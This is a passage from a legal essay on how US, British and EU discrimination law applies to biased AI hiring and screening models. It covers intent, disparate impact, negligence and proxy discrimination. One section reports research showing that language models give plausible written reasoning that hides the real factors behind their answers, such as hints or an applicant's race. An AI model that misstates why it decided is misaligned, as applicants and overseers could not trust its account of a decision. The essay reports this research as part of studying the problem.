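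Prejudice may also enter a model through the people who produced its training data. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to fire someone. A plaintiff could compare the model to the manager and old performance reviews to the report. The comparison fails because the supervisor in *Staub* had to intend the firing, whereas a supervisor who underrated Black staff in 2019 was probably not thinking about people who would apply in 2026.

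No court appears to have held that a model itself can intend to discriminate. One argument for treating a model as if it could is that a firm is generally liable when its recruiter rejects people for their race, even if the directors didn't know, and replacing the recruiter with software should not remove that liability. Courts have also sometimes accepted discrimination claims that involved no conscious motive. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court said that Title VII covers evaluations based on race even when they result from unthinking stereotypes.

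This argument works best for a language model that scores the same CV lower when it has a Black name on it. It does little to help applicants rejected by the postcode screener, whose only information about race is what can be inferred from the postcode. A recruiter who followed the same postcode rule, without knowing or caring who lived where, would not be discriminating intentionally either.

### The firm that finds a disparity and keeps the model

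*Feeney* covers policies that someone "reaffirmed" as well as those they first selected, so a firm that chose a screener innocently can still show discriminatory intent by keeping it. Suppose the firm in the first section learns in March that its selection rates are 40% and 20%. If it keeps the screener because a replacement would cost $200,000, it has reaffirmed the screener in spite of the gap. If a manager writes in an email that the new intake "fits in better", a jury could find that the firm kept it because of the gap. Often no one will write such an email, and the firm will simply not respond to the reported rates. That inaction is weak evidence that it wished to exclude anyone.

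A firm that never tests its system for unequal outcomes is even further from intending to discriminate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the health care example and found that its method could identify the less biased target using data on only 1,024 patients. A developer that skips a check requiring so little data may be careless, but carelessness does not amount to discriminatory intent.

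If a firm learns from a name-swap test that its model rejects some people only because they have a Black name, it can't easily describe the model as a neutral rule with an unfortunate effect. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The average was correct and nobody alleged hostility, but the Supreme Court held that the charge was intentional sex discrimination.

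A firm that knowingly keeps using a model that scores people by race is in a similar position. It would argue that it never adopted a racial rule and is only tolerating a defect. The applicant seems to have the better argument, because once the firm has tested the model, it knows what rule it is applying. This reasoning does not apply to the postcode screener, which treats everyone in the same postcode alike.

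### Would the answer change with the applicant's race?

Plaintiffs could try to focus on causation instead of searching for a motive. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described a simple test for causation, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. An expert can do almost exactly that with a model by running an applicant's own file again under another name. The same test isn't possible with a manager, who can't forget the applicant before judging her again.

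But causation does not by itself establish intent. In *Manhart* and *Bostock*, the employers knew they were taking sex, or something inseparable from it, into account. An employer that did not know names affected its model's scores can argue that race influenced the score but not any decision made by a person.

It is also unclear which details of the application the expert should change. If she changes only the name, the postcode screener passes the test. If she also changes the postcode, school and work history to those the applicant might have had as a white person, she is measuring the effects of segregation and unequal schooling. The intent claim is then very close to a disparate impact claim, but without the business necessity defence.

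Language models are partly random, so the same file can pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a model passes a file in 62 of 100 runs with a white name and in 55 with a Black name, and a Black applicant was rejected after a single run. If a white name never turns a pass into a failure, it would have changed the result in only about 7 of every 45 failures, or 16%. She can show that race lowered her chances, but not that she would probably have got the interview with a white name. Showing that race lowered her chances may be enough under Title VII's motivating factor test. An age case would be harder, because the Supreme Court requires older workers to prove that the decision would have been different but for their age.

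### Treating a proxy as the trait itself

In EU and British law, direct discrimination, the nearest equivalent of disparate treatment, doesn't require a hostile motive. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some common kinds of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination, though most scholars had assumed that biased algorithms belong under indirect discrimination, the equivalent of disparate impact.

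In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of pensionable age swim free at its pool. Pensionable age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because pensionable age was itself defined by sex.

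*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that a defendant can generally justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination, so the classification matters a great deal. It proposes two conditions for treating a model's use of a proxy as direct discrimination. The input must be capable of standing in for the protected trait, and the model must actually use it that way. Marking down the phrase "women's chess club" would be a strong candidate, while marking down a postcode would be a weaker one because people of every race live in most postcodes.

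The main difficulty is deciding how closely an input must track a protected trait to count as a proxy for it. If any correlation were enough, nearly every useful input would be unlawful, with no chance to justify it. If only a perfect match counted, a developer could escape liability by using ten imperfect proxies instead of one good one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* says American constitutional law has not settled when and why a feature stands in for race. In *Feeney*, Justice Stevens relied largely on the numbers. The veterans' preference disadvantaged about 2.95 million women but also 1.87 million men, which he thought was too many for a rule meant to favour men.

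*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) defines direct discrimination as treating a person badly and regarding the person's protected trait as a reason to do so. This definition would exclude many models, because an employer that doesn't know what its screener has learned doesn't regard anyone's race as a reason to treat them badly.

American law is closer to their view. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. Years of service tend to rise with age, but the Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying his pension is not in itself age discrimination. It would be if the employer used pension status as a proxy for age, on the assumption that those workers were old. An American plaintiff who relies on this proxy theory therefore has to show what somebody at the company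 was thinking.

### Refusing a free improvement

The Office of Legal Counsel treats an employer's refusal of a free, equally good alternative as a sign of intent, much as courts look for a strong inference of intent in voting cases under *Callais*. The strength of that inference depends on how often innocent firms also refuse. Suppose that 5 of every 100 firms with a gap want the gap, and all five reject a free alternative. If 30% of the other 95 also reject it, about 28 innocent firms refuse, and only 15% of refusals come from firms that wanted the gap. Refusal triples the probability of intent, from 5% to 15%, but this is far below the more-likely-than-not standard that civil plaintiffs must meet. Refusal alone would meet that standard only if no more than about 5% of innocent firms refused.

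These numbers are invented, but firms do have innocent reasons to refuse to switch. Engineers may distrust a model they have not used, or nobody may have time to replace the old one. A lawyer may also advise against switching because, on the Office's own stricter view, choosing a model for its racial results is intentional discrimination. A refusal made on that advice is better evidence of fear of a lawsuit than of a wish to exclude Black applicants.

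### Can a model's reasoning reveal why it decided?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might offer that text as a record of why it rejected an applicant. Researchers have found good reasons to doubt such records. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. When they instead suggested a wrong answer in the question, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

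They also tested for stereotyping by taking questions about two people from different groups, adding weak evidence against one, then moving that evidence to the other. The models tended to rely on the evidence when it supported the stereotyped answer and discount it when it didn't. A reader who saw only one version would see an explanation that seemed sensible and didn't mention race.

Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well enough for a court to rely on their stated reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and a hint in an exam question differs from a name on a CV.

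Evidence from hiring and lending supports the same conclusion. The written justifications that Karvonen and Marks checked never mentioned race or sex, even when changing the name changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such unstated factors. They altered one feature of an application at a time and looked for changes in decisions that the reasoning did not explain. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, they found effects of race, sex and less expected factors such as fluency in Spanish.

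A court should therefore treat a model's reasoning as strong evidence against the employer if it relies openly on an applicant's race, especially if someone at the company read it, but as only weak evidence of fairness if it cites just experience and qualifications. Human managers also give tidy reasons after the fact, but a plaintiff's lawyer can cross-examine a manager about what she remembers, whereas asking a model to explain an old decision only produces a new text.

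Researchers can instead examine the model's activations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a user's demographic traits from those activations, and found that chatbots infer these traits from stereotypical cues in a conversation. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity.

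A successful probe shows that information about race is present, but the model might not use it in the decision. To test for use, an expert has to change the internal representation and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks did this by editing out the directions for race and sex, and the gaps in interview rates mostly disappeared. The two experiments match the conditions of capacity and use that Weerts and colleagues set for proxies. But the edit might also have removed something correlated with race, such as information about neighbourhoods, so an opposing expert could object.

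Such evidence could show that a model scored an applicant partly by her apparent race, even if its written reasoning never mentioned race. But this would only identify a cause inside the software, and under current American law the plaintiff would still have to connect that cause to a person or company that wanted it or knowingly kept it. She would also need access to the model's activations, which only the developer has if the model is closed. If the developer's lawyers commissioned the experiment, the results may be privileged.

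## Which legal standard fits learned behaviour best?

A court that judges a trained model can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harm that somebody could have prevented, or it can blame a firm that did nothing wrong. The risk of each depends on which of four standards it applies:

- **Outcome with justification:** a firm must justify a model that produces a significant gap between groups, whatever anyone intended. This is the disparate impact rule in Title VII.
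- **Intent:** a firm is liable only if somebody there meant to treat people worse because of a protected trait.
- **Impact as evidence of intent:** a gap counts only if it suggests that somebody probably meant to discriminate.
- **Negligence:** a firm is liable if it failed to take reasonable care to find and reduce a gap it could have avoided.

### The case for each standard

Bains supports the outcome standard partly because it gives developers a reason to test their models and adjust the data or design. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) responds to the common complaint that AI models are black boxes. It points out that a hiring manager's mind is also a black box, and that under disparate impact law, hidden reasoning has always been judged by its results.

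Courts using this standard have to separate justified gaps from unjustified ones. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose comparing people who are similarly qualified. Suppose a firm interviews 56% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants. If it treated equally qualified people alike, the rates would still differ, at 56% and 44%, because more of the white applicants have relevant experience. Qualifications explain 12 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 8 are unjustified. A tester who also adjusted for postcode would treat a penalty for living in certain areas as legitimate, and her results would miss some of those 8 points. Statisticians call this included-variable bias.

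Supporters of the intent standard start from Gail Heriot's argument in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group. Officials enforcing a disparate impact rule could therefore choose whom to pursue. Justice Thomas, dissenting in the 2015 housing case, objected to presuming that an institution caused the racial gaps within it. He noted that for about 25 years, over 70% of National Basketball Association players had been Black. Justice Alito, in a separate dissent, described how landlords had sued the city of St Paul for enforcing its housing code, on the theory that the cost of repairs would hurt minority tenants.

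The FTC adds a moral objection in its August 2026 policy statement. It argues that a finding of discrimination brands someone a racist, so nobody should face one without clear evidence of a racist motive.

The Office of Legal Counsel would use impact as evidence of intent, so a court could infer a likely motive from the circumstances and plaintiffs would not have to prove what anyone was thinking. It supports this with a fable Chief Justice Burger mentioned in *Griggs*, in which a stork and a fox are offered milk. In the Office's reading, whoever offered the milk knew that one animal could not drink it and wanted that result. The fable fits a developer who hides a racial aim in a model, but most learned disparities involve no such person. Morenoff thinks even this standard allows too much. He admires the Office's constitutional analysis but says it does not reconcile the text of section 703(a)(2)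 with keeping any disparate impact liability.

A negligence standard falls between one based on intent and one based on outcome. In *Negligent Discrimination*, Oppenheimer (1993) argued that employers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable steps against discrimination they know about or should expect. He would also hold them liable for decisions with a discriminatory effect if they had not first examined their procedures, looked for less discriminatory alternatives and checked their own motives for stereotyping.

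Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, applies negligence to trained models. The plaintiff would have to show that the employer did not take due care, that this caused the discriminatory effect, and that the effect was reasonably foreseeable. Páez admits that causation and foreseeability are hard to prove for an opaque model. He suggests reinterpreting foreseeability and moving the burden of proof to the employer.

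American courts sometimes define negligence with a formula from a 1947 case. A precaution is reasonable if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a defect that would cost $100,000 to fix. The expected cost of testing and fixing is $30,000. If the defect would make 30 people lose jobs worth $50,000 each, the expected harm is 10% of $1.5 million, or $150,000, so skipping the test is negligent under this formula.

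The formula is awkward to apply to hiring, because 30 other people would get those jobs and total pay might not change. A court would have to count each wrongful rejection as a harm without subtracting the gain to the person hired instead. Courts already do this when they compensate a rejected applicant in a discrimination case.

### Five test cases

These five cases cover the main ways a gap can arise:

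1. **Hidden exclusion.** A developer wants fewer Black applicants to pass, so it builds a postcode penalty into a "reliability" score. The employer that buys the model doesn't know.
2. **Race inferred from names.** A language model marks down applicants with Black names, although nobody asked it to.
3. **Biased labels.** Supervisors underrated Black staff, and a model learned from their ratings.
4. **Accurate predictor.** A model predicts job performance well, and a larger share of one group's applicants would do the job well.
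5. **Chance.** A fair model happens to pass fewer people from one group.

The table classifies the first three cases as harms and the last two as innocent. A strict supporter of the intent standard would dispute the second and third, because on that view nobody discriminates in them.

| Case | Outcome with justification | Intent | Impact as evidence of intent | Negligence | Who holds the key evidence |
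|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden exclusion | Employer liable, and the developer if it is the employer's agent | Developer liable if its motive comes out; otherwise a missed harm | Missed harm if the score looks useful | Developer liable; employer too if it skipped a basic check | The developer |
| Race inferred from names | Employer liable if the overall gap is large enough; otherwise a missed harm | Missed harm until somebody at the firm knows | Usually a missed harm | Whoever skipped the name-swap test is liable | Anyone who can query the model |
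| Biased labels | Employer liable if the court looks behind the ratings | Missed harm | Usually a missed harm | Developer or employer liable if the bias was foreseeable | The employer |
| Accurate predictor | Nobody liable, but a small firm risks an unjust finding | Nobody liable | Nobody liable | Nobody liable after a reasonable search | The employer |
| Chance | Usually nobody liable; some risk of an unjust finding | Nobody liable | Nobody liable | Nobody liable after a reasonable check | The employer and developer |

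If a developer hides an exclusion in a hiring model, the deceived employer is innocent under the intent standard, and the plaintiff needs the developer's emails or design notes to prove intent. Even then, suing the developer under federal employment law would probably depend on the agent theory from the Workday case. Under the outcome standard, the employer is responsible for a model it did not understand. This is less harsh than it seems because the employer, unlike the rejected applicant, chose the vendor and can demand compensation from it in their contract.

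Treating impact as evidence of intent could fail here even though somebody intended the harm, because the Office of Legal Counsel presumes that ordinary tests are job-related. A developer could combine the postcode penalty with a skills test that predicts performance, and the whole score would serve a valid purpose. The plaintiff would have to obtain the model, show that it works just as well without the penalty, and show that the employer refused to remove it. An innocent employer would probably agree to remove it, so nobody would be liable for the people the model had already rejected.

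The outcome standard can also miss discrimination when a model infers race from names. Suppose a fair reading of the CVs would pass 50% of Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, but the model's penalty for Black names cuts the first figure to 45%. The selection rates are now equal and the adverse impact ratio is 1, so there is no disparity to support an outcome claim, even though one in ten of the Black applicants who should have passed lost an interview because of their name.

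A name-swap test would detect the penalty. Under negligence, the plaintiff could argue that any careful developer or employer would have run such a cheap test, whereas a firm is legally safer under the intent standard if it never runs one.

**Biased labels.** Páez recounts how Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on CVs from a ten-year period, most of them presumably from men. The tool marked down CVs that included the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected those penalties but could not rule out that the tool would discriminate in other ways, so it abandoned the project. Nothing suggests that anybody at Amazon wanted to exclude women. If the company had used the tool without checking it, a rejected woman would have had a strong negligence claim but a weak claim of intentional discrimination.

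The outcome standard can fail in this case if the court accepts a validation study based on the same biased ratings, which the model will predict well. Jung and colleagues' method would have the same problem if the tester used the ratings to measure qualifications. The plaintiff needs a second measure, such as how many boxes each worker packs in an hour. If Black and white staff pack equally fast but Black staff get lower ratings, the court has reason to distrust both the ratings and the study.

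Páez worries that opaque models make foreseeability hard to prove. That is less of a problem here, because the bias is in the ratings and anyone with the personnel files can look for it. Researchers had explained the danger to the EEOC by 2015, so a developer in 2026 could hardly claim it was unforeseeable. Thomas's objection is also weaker in this case than in the others, because the firm's own supervisors helped create the gap.

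When the model is an accurate predictor, Thomas's argument is strong because the firm did not create the difference between the groups. All four standards should clear the firm, but some would make it harder for the firm to defend itself. Under the intent standard, it can usually do so without a validation study. Under the outcome standard, a firm too small to run a validation study might lose despite having an accurate model if its vendor had no study it could use. Under the negligence standard, a court would ask only what a firm of its size could reasonably have done.

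Such unjust findings may be uncommon. Páez cites research in which disparate impact plaintiffs won 19.2% of federal appeals court decisions and 25.1% of trial court decisions in sampled years between 1983 and 2002. These figures aren't conclusive, because they omit settlements and employers who dropped a good test to avoid a suit.

At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 even-handed employers will show a statistically significant gap by chance. If each employer makes ten independent comparisons, about 400 of the 1,000 will show at least one. An employer accused because of a chance gap can still justify its practice, but it has to pay for the defence.

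A firm can run a trained model on several thousand other applicants, which it cannot do with a manager, and a gap due to luck should mostly disappear. If the gap remains, it may still be due to luck in which version of the model the firm has, because one version can produce worse results for women than another that is equally accurate. Nobody chose that result, but it will affect every woman who applies until somebody replaces the model. A firm that can switch to the fairer version for almost nothing should do so, and the outcome and negligence standards both give it a reason to look for one.

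### Separating blame from the remedy

The outcome-with-justification standard fits learned behaviour best when deciding whether a firm may keep using a model. Models often pick up disparities from names, labels and proxies without anyone wanting them, and the two standards based on intent miss most of those cases. A court can also order a firm to change a model without calling anyone a racist, which answers much of the FTC's moral objection.

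Negligence is the better test for damages, because making a careful firm pay for a gap it could not have foreseen is harder to defend. Title VII already ties its remedies to intent, but it has no level between intentional discrimination and disparate impact, so a vendor that never tested its model faces the same remedies as one that tested thoroughly. Congress could add damages for firms that skip obvious checks, which would also cover the name penalty that equal selection rates conceal.

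A duty of care has weaknesses too. "Reasonable" testing can become a formality, as when New York auditors tested hiring tools on randomly generated scores. A firm may also take reasonable care and still leave a gap in outcomes between groups, and the people it rejects would have no remedy under negligence alone. Negligence also would not avoid the constitutional dispute over liability for outcomes, since the Justice Department challenged Colorado's duty of reasonable care on equal protection grounds.

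### Are algorithms easier to check than people?

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the law professor Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. They divide a system into a training algorithm, which learns from past data, and a screener, which scores new applicants. Once people have chosen the target, the inputs and the past cases, standard training produces the screener more or less mechanically. An investigator can therefore look for discrimination in those few recorded decisions. If a manager had screened the applicants instead, she would have to reconstruct what happened while the manager looked at each CV, which takes about six seconds on average according to eye-tracking research.

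Their method could expose the hidden exclusion by having an outside expert train a new model on the firm's data, with the same inputs and target, and compare it with the firm's model. If the new model predicts much better, the developer may have weakened its own on purpose. A developer could instead hide its motive in the choice of target, for example by predicting punctuality because it expects this target to exclude a certain group. The firm's records might reveal this motive if its performance reviews had rewarded sales for ten years and barely mentioned punctuality.

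All of this requires the expert to have the training data, the target, the inputs, the code and the finished screener, so the firm must have kept them. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that some systems retrain so often that there is no stable version to inspect, and they suggest that the law might require firms to store more. They also warn that nobody can learn from a firm's files, even with full access, how rejected applicants would have done.

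The argument only partly applies to language models. An employer that rents one has no access to its training data, and a plaintiff could not afford to train another for comparison. But the plaintiff can detect a penalty for certain names by sending the model thousands of invented CVs, because the average over many runs is stable even though individual answers vary. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which researchers had prominent language models evaluate about 361,000 CVs and found consistent patterns by race and sex.

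An algorithm's average results are stable for one model with one set of instructions, but Kim and Eisler go too far when they say that an algorithm is always consistent. Karvonen and Marks found that new instructions can change a model's bias, and Workday says that its customers configure its tools in different ways. A plaintiff therefore has to test the version that rejected her, and often only the employer and the vendor know which version that was.

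Kim and Eisler conclude that disparate impact law is sound and that suits fail for lack of information, because "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see". They call for new infrastructure instead of new law. The Workday plaintiffs failed to get the company's bias tests or its customers' applicant data, which supports Kim and Eisler's diagnosis. But their remedy would probably need legislation as well, because firms have little reason to hand over such records voluntarily.

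### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

Britain adopted the idea behind *Griggs* in its Sex Discrimination Act 1975 and calls it indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must show that a "provision, criterion or practice" puts both her and her group at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then prove that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU directives set a very similar test, under which the means must be appropriate and necessary, and neither the Act nor the directives contain a four-fifths rule.

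The justification defence is usually harder to establish than its American equivalent, because judges weigh the benefit of a practice against the harm it does. In the earlier example, using commuting distance raises the retailer's accuracy score by 0.002 but leads to 7 fewer interviews for every 100 Black applicants. That gain might satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, but a British tribunal would probably find the practice disproportionate.

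In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a disparity that nobody could explain, as is common with trained models. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40% of the rate of white candidates, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.1%. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to show why the test disadvantaged them. The court disagreed, because the statute requires a link between the practice and the disadvantage but does not require claimants to explain that link. An employer can still defeat an individual claim by showing that the candidate failed for another reason, such as not turning up. An applicant rejected by an opaque model could use the same reasoning to support a claim without working out what the model had learned.

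In Britain, intent also affects the remedy for indirect discrimination. If an employer did not mean to discriminate, an employment tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation, but it can still award compensation afterwards.

Courts have decided few cases about algorithms. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike, and ordered it to pay €50,000. Deliveroo's system gave riders with better reliability scores the first choice of shifts, and riders lost points for cancelling late, whether they were ill, on strike or careless. No one showed that the company had intended to punish strikers, but it had designed the system to ignore the reasons for an absence. In Britain, Uber Eats settled a claim in 2024 by a Black courier who lost access to his account after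 failing the app's facial recognition checks, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was biased.

The nearest British equivalent to a negligence standard is the duty to consider how one's actions affect equality, which applies only to public bodies. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. It reached this conclusion without finding that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse for failing to check.

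EU law also makes it riskier for an employer to keep its methods secret. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned nearly 7% less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could follow. The Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system is that opaque, statistics on average pay can shift the burden to the employer to prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but a judge may count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as evidence against it. If American courts followed *Danfoss*, a vendor that withheld its model could not benefit from the plaintiff's inability to explain how it works.

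### The EU's rule on sensitive data

Comparing outcomes by ethnicity requires data that EU data protection law generally forbids firms to process. The EU AI Act of 2024 originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools. Employers and lenders that merely used those tools could not rely on the exception.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It covers companies that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A company may now use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

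- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

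Age and sex are not among the sensitive categories, so a firm could already test for gaps by age or sex under ordinary data protection rules. The change matters most for ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation.

Most companies gain the new permission without a duty to look for bias, and Article 4a states that the broader exception does not create one. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it, which resembles the duty of care that Oppenheimer and Páez want. But the EU postponed the start date for hiring and credit tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

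The conditions protect people's privacy, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check a firm's work. The ban on sharing could stop an employer from sending ethnicity data to an independent auditor, unless the auditor counts as working on the employer's behalf. The duty to delete contrasts with California's rule that employers must keep data from automated decisions for four years. An applicant who sues a European employer two years after a rejection may find that the ethnicity data used in its bias test have been deleted.
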